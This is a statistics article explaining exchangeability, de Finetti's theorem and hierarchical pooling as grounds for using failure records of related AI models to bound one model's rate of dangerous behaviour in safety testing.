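# Exchangeability and partial exchangeability as the justification for pooling failure data across systems

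## The problem of learning about one system from the failures of others

Pooling failure data means using the records of several systems to estimate how often one of them will fail. Engineers and statisticians do it because a reliable system seldom fails, so its own record contains few failures, while the records of a group of similar systems may contain many. The estimate may be wrong if the systems are less similar than assumed. Statisticians express the assumption of similarity as a judgment that the systems are exchangeable, which means roughly that swapping their labels would not change the probabilities one assigns to their failures. If they make the weaker judgment that this holds only within known groups, they call the systems partially exchangeable.

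Suppose an AI model, A, is tested for a dangerous behaviour in 300 independent trials and never shows it. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so A's testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. Two other models, B and C, which were built from the same base weights (learned parameters) as A, then take the same test, and each fails 3 of 300 trials. Should these failures change the 1% bound on A, even though A itself has not changed, and if so, by how much?

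### What 300 clean trials establish

A failure rate is the long-run frequency of failures per trial, per hour or per use, under stated conditions. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, treat the reliability of an engineered system as a function of its design, production, usage, maintenance and later changes, so one design can have many failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about AI models: the measured rate of harmful outputs depends on the model, how testers provoke it and the rule they use to score it. A's 1% bound therefore applies to the conditions of this test.

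When the trials are independent and the failure rate is a fixed number p, the number of failures in n trials follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k failures is C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail. At a rate of 1%, 300 trials produce exactly 3 failures, the expected number, about 23% of the time and no failures about 5% of the time. If no failures are observed, setting the probability of that result to 1 − c and solving for p gives an upper bound on the rate at confidence c. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives this bound as 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n). At 95% confidence, 29, 299 and 2,995 trials without a failure put the rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1% respectively. The bound at that confidence is approximately 3/n, the "rule of three", which Kaur traces to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

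The Poisson distribution is the usual model for systems that run continuously and have no separate trials to count. In this model, the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure. An agent that fails on average once in 500 hours will average two failures in 1,000 hours, and the probability that it has none is e⁻², about 14%.

Neither distribution includes any information about B and C. Using that information requires a prior, a probability distribution over A's failure rate before A's trials, which the trials then update to a posterior. A beta prior makes the arithmetic easy, because Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k) after k failures in n trials. A tester who starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, ends at Beta(1, 301) after 300 trials without a failure. The average of that posterior is 0.33%, and 95% of its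 probability lies below 0.99%, almost the same bound as before. If the tester instead starts from Beta(3, 199), as if there had already been 2 failures in 200 trials, the same 300 trials lead to Beta(3, 499), and the bound is 1.25%, a difference due entirely to the prior.

### Complete, no and partial pooling

One option is no pooling, which estimates each model's failure rate from its own data alone, so A's bound stays at 0.99%. Complete pooling assumes that all three models have the same failure rate. The combined record is then 6 failures in 900 trials, and the bound on the common rate, and therefore on A's rate, is 1.31%. If the rule for release is that the rate must be below 1% with 95% confidence, A passes under no pooling and fails under complete pooling, on the same data.

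Partial pooling lies between the two, letting each system have its own rate but giving some weight to the other systems' data. A crude version counts each trial of B or C as a third of a trial of A, which turns their record into 2 failures in 200 and produces the Beta(3, 199) prior above.

| Treatment of B and C | Failures and trials counted | 95% upper bound on A's rate |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0 in 300 | 0.99% |
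| Partial pooling, at one-third weight | 2 in 500 | 1.25% |
| Complete pooling | 6 in 900 | 1.31% |

Most of the change occurs by the time the weight reaches one third, so in this case whether B and C are included at all matters a good deal, and more than whether they get full weight.

Pooling can move A's bound in either direction. Had B and C failed only once each, complete pooling would have lowered the bound to 0.70%, because 2 failures in 900 trials are stronger evidence of a low rate than none in 300. With two failures each, the bound would have stayed at about 1%. So including a related system that has failed does not always raise the bound for the system of interest. The effect depends on how many trials the related system went through, and an incident report that omits this number cannot be used in the calculation without guessing it.

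The counts here are not enough to determine which kind of pooling is right. If the three models had the same failure rate, each of the six failures would have a two-thirds chance of falling on B or C, and the chance of all six doing so is about 9%. That is too high to rule out a common rate, though it is low enough that the counts give little support for one.

The Stan project, which makes software for Bayesian statistics, illustrates the three kinds of pooling with the batting records of 18 baseball players, each with 45 attempts early in the 1970 season. Together they hit safely in about 27% of attempts. Roberto Clemente began with 18 hits in 45, or 40%, and hit 35% over the rest of the season. Max Alvis began at 16% and went on to hit 20%. Both men's later results fell between their early records and the group average. Partial pooling would have put its forecasts there too, because it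 pulls each player's early record towards the average, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. Over all 18 players, forecasting with the group average produces about a third of the total squared error produced by forecasting with each player's own early record.

Shrinkage improves estimates across a group but can still be misleading about a given member. The baseball player Thurman Munson got hits in 18% of his early at-bats and 32% of his later ones. The later figure was well above the group's average, so an estimate pulled toward that average would still have been too low. People responsible for one AI model face the same risk, because they need an accurate estimate for that model in particular.

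In practice, analysts usually fit a hierarchical model instead of picking a weight by hand. The model treats each system's rate as a draw from a population distribution and estimates the spread of that population along with the rates. The more the systems seem to differ, the less each system's estimate draws on data from the others. The Stan example describes complete pooling as zero variance between systems and no pooling as infinite variance. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a project of the UK AI Security Institute, applies this method to AI evaluation, where a test may yield fewer than 20 data points because each one is expensive. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignore the grouping in such data gave biased estimates of performance.

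These results support partial pooling once there is a sensible group, but they don't show which systems belong in it. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that an analyst might group models from one family or developer, expecting similar models to perform similarly, but that expectation comes from the analyst. Three models also provide very little information about the spread between them, so the results depend heavily on the prior for that spread. Someone still has to judge whether A, B and C have any known differences that are relevant to failure.

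### What two AI models can have in common

That judgment depends on how developers make models. A language model is a neural network with a very large number of parameters, called weights, that training adjusts. The training recipe is the data, architecture, objectives and settings that the developer uses. The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end with different weights. A long first stage of training usually produces the base weights. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the base weights, often to make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

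Two AI systems can then stand in five relationships:

| Relationship | What the systems share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights in two deployments | Every learned parameter | Safeguards, tools, instructions, users |
| Two fine-tuned versions of one base | The base weights | The later training, and so the final weights |
| Two trainings of one recipe with different seeds | Data, architecture, objectives, settings | The weights themselves |
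| Successive models of one developer | Many methods and often much of the data | Scale, recipe, weights |
| Models of different developers | Public data and published methods, in part | Almost everything else |

The table ranks pairs of systems by how much they share, but two systems can share a great deal and still fail at different rates, so a higher row isn't necessarily better evidence. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with stricter safeguards on Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. Yet *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the commentator paddo (2026), points to a 5.1-point gap between the 5.1 pair in Anthropic's own results on the benchmark Terminal-Bench.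 The cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap, on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

The safeguards can also pass a request to a different model as a fallback. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on that fallback. Those are failures of the deployment, but they are little evidence about the weights that Fable and Mythos share. A model's scaffold, the software through which it uses tools and carries out tasks, raises a similar difficulty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyses results across nine benchmarks, has separate terms for the model, the scaffold and their combination, because any of them may account for a score.

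In the opening case, A and its siblings are fine-tuned versions of one base model. B's three failures are a serious warning about A if the dangerous tendency is already in the base weights and fine-tuning only hides it, but they are hardly a warning if B's own fine-tuning introduced it. The testers cannot tell which is true just from knowing that the models share a base.

Careful analysts do not assume that training runs behave identically, even when the runs differ only in random seed. Such runs look like the easiest case for pooling because nobody chose the differences between them. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models carry grammatical habits from one language to another, trained 72 models, with three seeds for each of 24 experimental settings. Its statistical model gives every run its own term, so the three runs in a setting can have different success rates.

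### Whether trials are alike and whether systems are alike

The same study also has a term for each test item. The two terms correspond to two questions that people easily confuse. One is whether repeated trials of a single system are alike, so that 300 trials count as 300 pieces of evidence. The other is whether several systems are alike, so that trials of one are evidence about another.

The answer to the question about trials can change A's bound even without data from B and C. Suppose A's 300 prompts were 30 templates with ten paraphrases each. A model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the next. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1.9%.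 Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate, but it changes the bound more than complete pooling with B and C did.

An expert who sends 300 probes, choosing each one based on the last answer, is in an even worse position, because Kaur counts the whole sequence as one trial. The expert would have to start afresh to get a second. Published figures also do not always make clear what is being counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports 4 bad results among 328 prompts, although the testers sampled five responses to each prompt. The rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, cannot be calculated from those numbers.

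Whether a system's trials are sound is a separate question from whether two systems are alike. A's tests may use fresh prompts, avoid clusters and match realistic conditions, yet still not show whether B is like A. The two questions are easiest to confuse when the system of interest has not changed, because the old tests still apply to it. A failure elsewhere can still be relevant, because the old tests left a range of possible failure rates, and the failure may make the higher rates in that range more plausible.

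A safety argument for an unchanged system therefore depends on how alike the systems are, whether another system's record is used or set aside. Anthropic has made such judgments about similarity openly. In a pilot report on the risks of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) extended its argument to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which did not meet its conditions for coverage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February and *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview both list experience with prior models among the grounds for their assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August makes that experience a numbered claim in its argument that hidden, severe misalignment is unlikely in current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to the August report for its own rating of the risk as low.

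If the good record of earlier models counts in favour of a new one, their failures must count against it, unless the developer can name a difference that bears on the failure. Anthropic accepted this in September 2026, when it rated the risk from Mythos 5.1 as low rather than very low, citing recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The owners of model A have the same choice to make about B and C. If they don't pool the data and leave the bound at 1%, they are making the strong assumption that failure rates vary so widely among models with the same base weights that knowing two of them gives no information about the third.

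## De Finetti's theorem and what it proves

Probability theory gives an exact form to the judgment that B and C are enough like A to matter. Random quantities X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same however someone rearranges the labels:

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_π(1), …, Xₙ = x_π(n)) for every permutation π of 1, …, n.

An infinite sequence is exchangeable if reordering the outcomes in any finite part of it leaves their joint probability unchanged. When each outcome is either a failure (1) or a success (0), the probability of a record then depends only on how many failures it contains, so 011, 101 and 110 are equally probable. Poirier (2010) notes in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* that specifying the probabilities of all possible records of N outcomes takes 2ᴺ − 1 numbers in general, but only N under exchangeability. For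 ten trials, the count falls from 1,023 to 10.

Bruno de Finetti presented the idea at a congress in Bologna in 1928, in a paper that Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) translated into English as *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*. His examples of trials that meet the condition are throws of a coin or die and spins of a roulette wheel. A marksman's shots do not meet it, because the marksman improves with practice and then tires. Rainy days do not meet it either, because they come in spells. The condition also fails when an AI tester chooses each prompt based on the last answer, because a failure late in the session then means something different from a failure at the start.

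### Exchangeability and independence

Statisticians more often assume that trials are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Such trials are always exchangeable, but exchangeable trials need not be independent. Saunders (2026) illustrates this in *Am I Allowed a Hierarchy?*, an essay on hierarchical models, by drawing three balls without replacement from an urn with three red and two blue balls. The probability of red, blue, red is 3/5 × 2/4 × 2/3 = 1/5, and the probability of blue, red, red is 2/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/5. The numerators are the same numbers in a different order, and the denominators do not change. But the draws are dependent. The second ball is red with probability 3/5 if the first ball's color is unknown, 1/2 if the first was red, and 3/4 if it was blue.

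Independent trials can also fail to be exchangeable. In another of Saunders's examples, someone draws one ball from each of three urns. Each urn holds one red ball, and the first holds one blue ball, the second two and the third three. No draw affects any other, but the order of the colors matters to anyone who knows which urn is which, because red, blue, red has probability 1/12 and blue, red, red only 1/24.

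Exchangeable outcomes can depend on one another, and Poirier points out that this is why earlier outcomes can inform predictions of later ones. If A's trials were independent with a failure rate that the testers already knew, 300 clean results would not change their forecast for the next trial.

### The theorem and a sketch of its proof

De Finetti's theorem says which kinds of dependence are possible when the sequence has no end. If an infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every record with k failures in n trials,

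P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

If independent trials each fail with probability θ, that record has probability θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of θ, weighted by μ. The sequence therefore behaves as if someone had drawn θ from μ without revealing it, then run independent trials with that failure probability.

If μ puts equal weight on failure rates of 0.1% and 5%, the first trial fails with probability 2.55%, the average of the two. If it fails, the higher rate becomes much more plausible, and the probability that the next trial fails rises to 4.9%. The trials are dependent in this way only when θ is unknown, because they are independent given θ.

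The distribution μ is a prior, like the Beta(1, 1) distribution that A's testers started from and appeared to choose as an extra assumption. Poirier stresses that the existence of a prior is instead a conclusion of the theorem. Someone who judges an endless run of trials exchangeable, and has consistent probabilities for them, already has a prior, even if they have never written it down.

McGill University's *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023), a set of lecture notes, proves the result by starting from a long finite sequence. Let N be much larger than n, and let the N outcomes contain s failures altogether. Exchangeability makes all arrangements of those s failures equally probable. The first n outcomes are then like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn that holds N balls, s of them red, and the probability that exactly k are red is

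C(s, k) C(N − s, n − k) / C(N, n).

Nobody knows s in advance, so the probability of k failures in the first n trials is the average of this expression over the distribution of s. De Finetti's 1928 paper contains the same relation.

As N grows with n fixed, replacing the balls between draws makes less difference, because removing a few balls from a very large urn hardly changes its composition. Two draws without replacement from an urn with 3 red balls in 5 are both red with probability 0.30. With 300 red balls in 500, the probability is 0.3595. With replacement, it is 0.36 for either urn. In the limit, the urn formula becomes the binomial formula C(n, k) rᵏ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where r = s/N is the fraction of failures in the long sequence.

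For each N, the fraction r has some distribution. By Helly's theorem, a subsequence of these distributions converges, and μ is the limit. Dividing by C(n, k), the number of records with k failures, gives the formula for a single record. *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) takes the same route using little more than counting, whereas de Finetti's first proof used more advanced tools.

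In the proof, θ is the fraction of trials that would fail if the trials went on for ever, which is the failure rate in the sense used so far. μ describes someone's uncertainty about that fraction. Statisticians disagree about whether θ is a fact about the system or only a convenient way of organising opinions about it.

### Pólya's urn

The Pólya urn shows how surprising the theorem is. The urn starts with two red balls and one blue. Each time someone draws a ball, they return it and add another of the same colour. Every red draw makes the next red draw more likely, so the chance of red keeps changing, and nothing in the urn looks like a fixed failure rate.

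The draws are nevertheless exchangeable. Red, blue, red has probability 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 = 1/10, and blue, red, red has probability 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/10. The same happens at any length. In a record with k red draws out of n, the red draws contribute the numerators 2, 3, …, k + 1, the blue draws contribute 1, 2, …, n − k, and the denominators run 3, 4, …, n + 2, whatever the order. The probability of the record is therefore

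2 (k + 1)! (n − k)! / (n + 2)!.

The scheme can go on for ever, so the theorem applies, and some μ must give the same probabilities. That μ is the Beta(2, 1) distribution, whose density at θ is 2θ. Putting it into de Finetti's formula gives

∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ 2θ dθ = 2 (k + 1)! (n − k)! / (n + 2)!,

exactly as before. For two reds in three draws this is 2 × (1/4 − 1/5) = 1/10.

An observer who sees only the colours can't distinguish the growing urn from a coin with a fixed bias sampled from Beta(2, 1), however many draws they watch. In each run of the urn, the proportion of red converges to a limit. The limit varies between runs, averages 2/3, and exceeds 71% about half the time.

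The number of balls at the start determines how fast the observer learns. With two red and one blue, a single red draw raises the chance of another from 67% to 75%. With 200 red and 100 blue, it rises only to 66.8%. The Beta(3, 199) prior that a tester could use for model A corresponds to an urn that starts with 3 red balls, standing for failures, and 199 blue ones. After 300 trials without a failure, the urn holds 3 red balls in 502, so the probability that the next trial fails is 0.6%.

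### From the trials of one system to the rates of many

Up to this point the theorem has concerned a single system. To bring in B and C, the testers apply it twice: to the trials of each model, and then to the failure rates of the models. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives a formula for each level. If the trials of one system are exchangeable, then

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | θ) p(θ) dθ,

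where ∏ means a product over the n trials. For yes-or-no outcomes p(xᵢ | θ) is θ for a failure and 1 − θ for a success, so this is de Finetti's formula again, with a density p(θ) in place of μ. If there are m systems with failure rates θ₁, …, θₘ, and these rates are themselves exchangeable, then

p(θ₁, …, θₘ) = ∫ ∏ᵢ p(θᵢ | φ) p(φ) dφ.

Here p(θ | φ) is the population distribution of failure rates. The symbol φ stands for its unknown features, such as its average and spread, and p(φ) is the hyperprior, a prior over those features. The two formulas make up the hierarchical model.

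Each level needs its own judgment of exchangeability. For example, if A's prompts are clusters of paraphrases, swapping labels across clusters changes the probabilities, so the trials are at best partially exchangeable.

At the level of systems, the testers have to ask whether, before seeing any results, they would have thought "A fails at 2% and B at 0.1%" just as probable as the reverse. They can answer yes even if they are certain that the two rates differ, as long as they have no idea which is higher. They can also answer yes and later estimate different rates for A and B, because exchangeability concerns the probabilities they held before the results came in.

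Bernardo works through a case in which the measurements follow normal distributions. The estimate for system i is

ωᵢ x̄ᵢ + (1 − ωᵢ) x̄, with ωᵢ = nᵢσ₀² / (nᵢσ₀² + σ²).

Here x̄ᵢ is the average of the system's nᵢ results, x̄ is a weighted average over all systems, σ² is the variance of results within a system, and σ₀² is the between-system variance, which measures how much the true averages differ. The formula gives an exact weight for the shrinkage seen earlier in the baseball records. The normal distribution fits rare failures badly, but the formula still gives a rough idea of what happens to the estimate for A, which had no failures in 300 trials, while the three models together failed 0.67% of the time.

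| Standard deviation of true failure rates across models | Weight on A's own record | Estimate of A's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 4% | 0.64% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 53% | 0.31% |
| 2 percentage points | 95% | 0.03% |

Exchangeability is compatible with every row of the table, and even with giving B and C no weight at all. If the testers knew the population distribution exactly, the three rates would be independent draws from it. They would still be exchangeable, but B's failures would carry no information about A, because the testers would have nothing left to learn about the population. B's failures are evidence about A only because the testers are unsure what the population is like. Accepting that two models are exchangeable therefore doesn't commit a developer to pooling their records. But a difference between A's and B's failure rates isn't enough to justify ignoring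 B's failures.

### What the theorem leaves open

Bernardo describes the result as an existence theorem that does not specify the prior. De Finetti gave a similar warning in 1928 about a popular formula, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), for the probability of success after r successes and s failures. He complained that people "frequently used (and even abused)" it, since it is exact only when all long-run frequencies are equally likely beforehand.

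Exchangeability leaves more for the analyst to assume about systems than about trials. A yes-or-no trial has only one possible form for p(x | θ), so the analyst has to choose only the prior. A failure rate, however, can be any number between 0 and 1. The general theorem that covers such quantities, which Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage proved in 1955, allows a population of any shape, so an analyst who gives the population a beta or normal shape adds an assumption that exchangeability does not imply. Poirier doubts the practical value of the general theorem, because it is hard to imagine specifying a prior over all possible distributions.

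Having a definite opinion about each system separately does not help either. Saunders imagines an election expert who draws the same curve for the Democrats' share of House seats in every state. An angel then reveals that the Democrats will win every seat in Washington. The expert's curves are consistent with revising the forecast for Washington alone, raising every state to 100%, or doing something in between. Testers who give A, B and C the same prior are in the same position until they specify how closely the three rates are related.

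Data can fill some of the gap, but short records fill less than one might expect. *On rigidity of infinite exchangeable sequences* (Newman, 2026) compares a population whose failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100% with one in which half the systems have a failure rate of about 21% and half about 79%. If each system has just three trials, both populations produce 0, 1, 2 or 3 failures with probability 1/4 each, so an analyst could not tell them apart even with records from a million systems. With four trials per system, the populations differ only slightly. The probability of exactly two failures is 20% under the even spread and 16.7% under the two-rate population, so telling them apart reliably would still take hundreds of systems.

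The choice between these populations matters a great deal for a safety bound. For a system that has failed all three of its trials, the probability that its failure rate is above 90% is 34% if the population is evenly spread and zero if the population has two rates. Yet both models fit the three-trial data equally well and give nearly the same probability of failure on the next trial, 80% and 78%. Testers deciding whether to release a model care about the worst plausible failure rate, and the answer may depend on a feature of the population that they cannot determine from their data.

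### When there are only a few systems

The theorem also needs a sequence that could continue without end. Without this condition, its conclusion can fail even for two systems. Suppose a supplier is known to have fitted a defective part in exactly one of two otherwise identical machines. The machine with that part will fail, but nobody knows which one it is. The outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have probability 1/2, and swapping the labels changes nothing, so the pair is exchangeable.

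If the pair were a mixture of independent draws, the probability that both machines fail, which is zero, would equal ∫ θ² dμ(θ). Since θ² is never negative, this integral can be zero only if θ = 0 with probability 1. The probability that neither machine fails is also zero and would equal ∫ (1 − θ)² dμ(θ), which requires θ = 1 with probability 1. These two conditions contradict each other, so no such μ exists. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, credit the example to the statistician Persi Diaconis. The pair also cannot be extended to three exchangeable machines, because every two machines would need different outcomes, and among three yes-or-no outcomes at least two must agree.

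In the example, if the first machine fails, the second will not. This can't happen in a mixture, because the covariance between any two outcomes equals the variance of θ, which is never negative. With nothing else known, learning that one system has failed either raises the probability that another will fail or leaves it unchanged. Analysts who use a hierarchical model build in this assumption. It is usually reasonable, but exchangeability alone does not guarantee it.

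A small group that belongs to a much larger exchangeable pool comes close to satisfying the theorem. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, proved how close. Let k be the number of systems under study and n the number in the pool, including those k. For some mixture of independent draws, the largest difference between the true probability of any event and the probability that the mixture gives it is at most

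- 2k/n, if each outcome is yes or no;
- k(k − 1)/2n, if the outcomes can take any values, as failure rates can.

Their measure of distance is twice this difference, so the figures in their paper are twice as large. The argument compares drawing with and without replacement, as in the proof of the main theorem. Independent draws from a pool of n systems can pick the same system twice, which cannot happen in a sample of different systems. The probability of a repeat in k draws is at most k(k − 1)/2n. In the example of the defective part, k and n are both 2, so the bound is 1/2. The difference is as large as the bound allows, because the true probability of "exactly one fails" is 1 and no mixture gives it a probability above 1/2.

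The bound is rarely a concern for the trials of one model. If 300 prompts come from an exchangeable pool of 60,000, the difference is at most 0.01. Testers can easily generate prompts, but models are much scarcer. *Concentration Inequalities for Exchangeable Tensors and Matrix-valued Data* (2026) gives the general rule that the pool must be much larger than the square of the number under study. Three models need a pool of 300 to reduce the difference to 0.01, and ten models need 4,500.

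For rare events, though, a bound on the ratio of the true probability to the mixture probability is more useful than a bound on their difference, since an error of 0.01 is large for something that happens 1% of the time. Ye, Bergh and Datta (2026), in *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure*, trace such a bound to Freedman, who observed that the true probability of any event is at most nᵏ(n − k)!/n! times its probability under the mixture. The two bounds compare as follows for three models.

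| Models in the exchangeable pool | Largest possible gap in probability | Largest factor by which the mixture can understate an event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No useful limit | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

With a pool of ten comparable models, some hierarchical model understates the probability of any given disaster by no more than about 39%. That error is tolerable when the failure rate itself is uncertain by a factor of several. But the bound applies only to one particular mixture, built from the testers' own probabilities for the whole pool, so it doesn't cover an analyst who picks a hyperprior for convenience. With only a handful of models, the choice of hyperprior is probably a greater danger than the shortness of the sequence.

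Testers can also imagine a larger pool than the one they have. De Finetti required only that further trials "can at least be conceived". An endless series of models trained on one recipe with different random seeds is easy to imagine, because the developer could keep running the recipe. Further fine-tuned versions of one base model are also easy to imagine if someone can say what process would choose the fine-tuning. A developer's successive flagship models are harder. Each has a new recipe, nobody can say what an endless series of them would look like, and their order matters, as it does for the shots of a marksman who is still improving.

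Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, prefers to work with the finite version in practice and to keep the infinite one for approximation and insight. The finite version is easy to use for a small pool. The testers give a probability to each possible number of dangerous models in the pool and then treat the models as balls in an urn. If there are five models and every number from 0 to 5 is equally probable, finding that B is dangerous raises the probability that A is dangerous from 1/2 to 2/3. If the testers know instead that contaminated data went into exactly one of the five, and that this alone makes a model dangerous, the models are still exchangeable, but the same finding about B lowers the probability for A from 1/5 to zero.

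## Whether exchangeability describes beliefs or the world

Those two calculations could be about the same five models and differ only in what the testers know, so exchangeability seems to be a fact about the testers. But people usually justify pooling failure records by pointing to the systems' shared base weights or design. The choice of justification affects whether any test result could show that the judgment of exchangeability was wrong.

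### A judgment about information

De Finetti held that exchangeability describes only the assessor's beliefs. Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* quotes the preface to his 1974 textbook, where he wrote that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared belief in objective probability to belief in fairies and witches. On this view, A's 1% failure rate is a way of organising someone's expectations about A's trials, not a property of A like its number of parameters.

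Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, takes a similar position, though he describes a statistical model as a relationship between a person and the world. In his definition, quantities are exchangeable for you given what you know, K, and you may change your mind if K changes. A regulator who knows only that three models share a base model can therefore judge them exchangeable, while the developer, who knows that model B's fine-tuning data skipped a safety filter, cannot. These judgments are consistent because they are based on different information.

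Subjectivists require a person's probabilities to be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, so no set of bets can guarantee the person a loss. Coherence does not require treating A and B alike, and someone who expects A to fail 2% of the time and B 0.1% for no reason is still coherent. The symmetry comes from the person's information, because someone who knows of no relevant difference between A and B has no grounds for thinking either one more likely to have the higher failure rate. Coherence then commits that person to whatever follows from the symmetry, including the conclusion of de Finetti's theorem.

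One odd consequence, as Saunders points out, is that exchangeability is easier to justify the less one knows. A developer could keep the judgment defensible by never investigating how its models differ. The subjective view requires K to include everything the developer knows, so it cannot discard inconvenient facts, but it does not have to look for more. An outsider can reasonably object that the developer should have looked, but that objection is about diligence, not probability.

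### Schools with known differences

The statistician Oscar Kempthorne raised the best-known objection in 1972, in the discussion of a paper on hierarchical models by Lindley and Adrian Smith. He doubted that an exchangeable prior for schools was realistic, because the records showed that schools differed widely and that students from different social and ethnic backgrounds performed differently on tests.

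Andrew Gelman, a statistician who works on hierarchical models, replied in 2022 that Kempthorne had confused "exchangeable" with "identical". Gelman is right that exchangeable schools may differ widely. But Kempthorne also made the stronger point that the records contained information about which schools did better. Anyone who has seen those records no longer thinks school 1 is as likely to do better than school 2 as to do worse.

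Gelman responds by putting the known differences into the model. An analyst can use a school's earlier results as a covariate, or fit a mixture of several populations if only some schools resemble each other. Only what remains after these adjustments has to be exchangeable. Saunders's election expert, for example, might expect the Democrats to win about 90% of seats in Washington, 80% in Oregon and 70% in California. These beliefs are not exchangeable, but subtracting 20 points for Washington and 10 for Oregon makes them so.

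Gelman himself considers exchangeability without covariates a strong assumption when covariates are available. Leaving one out amounts to assuming that its effect is exactly zero, which is almost never true. In a similar example, also about schools, Lindley notes that England publishes league tables based on examination results alone, while many people think a comparison should also include how well the pupils were doing when they arrived.

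So Kempthorne thought that known differences rule out a hierarchical model, but they rule out only the simplest one. Gelman's remedy works only for differences that someone has thought of and recorded. If B and C fail because of an unnoticed flaw in their fine-tuning, no covariate will represent it.

### How far data can establish similarity

In *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993) regard judgments of similarity as more basic than judgments of probability, and as central to all statistical work. They extend de Finetti's idea to describing data without specifying any probabilities. For example, anyone who adds B's failures to C's in an incident table is already treating them as failures of the same kind. Draper and colleagues also examine how far data can support such judgments in inference and prediction, and how far the judgments must rest on "pure faith".

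Some faith is unavoidable because a prediction is about something nobody has observed yet. Testers can compare A's test record with B's and find them alike, but they cannot compare either record with what A will do after release. Lindley gives the example of physicists measuring the gravitational constant, who reasonably treat repeated measurements made at one place and time as exchangeable and calculate a margin of error from the scatter. Later estimates usually fall outside that margin, because all the measurements in a session share a bias that does not show up in the scatter. A's 300 trials could have the same problem if the test environment differs from real use in a way that affects every trial.

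Saunders asks whether any facts about the world could make a hierarchical model the wrong choice, and finds few cases, because the model includes no pooling and complete pooling as its extremes. The exceptions are quantities whose order or layout matters, such as measurements over time, places on a map or nodes in a network. A developer's successive models are probably another exception.

The fact that a hierarchical model can represent almost any situation is a weaker defence of pooling than it may seem. The version an analyst has fitted may still not represent the actual situation, especially when there are so few systems that the result depends on the hyperprior.

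### Whether data can refute the judgment

Suppose a model fails 6 of 300 trials. In one record, the failures are scattered, with no two in a row. In another, they occur on trials 201 to 206. Someone who judges the trials exchangeable must draw the same conclusion from both records, because only the number of failures matters. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, they will put the chance that the next trial fails at 7/302, or 2.3%, in either case.

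Most engineers who saw the second record would suspect an outage or a bad batch of inputs. Under exchangeability, six failures can fall in about 963 billion equally probable sets of positions, and only 295 of these put all six in a row, so the chance of a single unbroken run is about 3 in 10 billion. This low probability does not by itself refute exchangeability, because any particular scattered pattern has a chance of only 1 in 963 billion. The run is suspicious because another explanation makes it far more probable. Lindley argues that, in general, one can reject a model only in favour of an alternative that appears better.

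An obvious alternative is a Markov chain, in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous trial failed. Suppose the failure rates after a success and after a failure are separate unknowns, each equally likely beforehand to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the first trial is equally likely to succeed or fail. The two models compare as follows.

| | Scattered failures | Six failures in a row |
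|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exact record under exchangeability | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Probability of the exact record under the Markov chain | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Which model the record favours | Exchangeability, by 12 to 1 | Markov chain, by 40 million to 1 |

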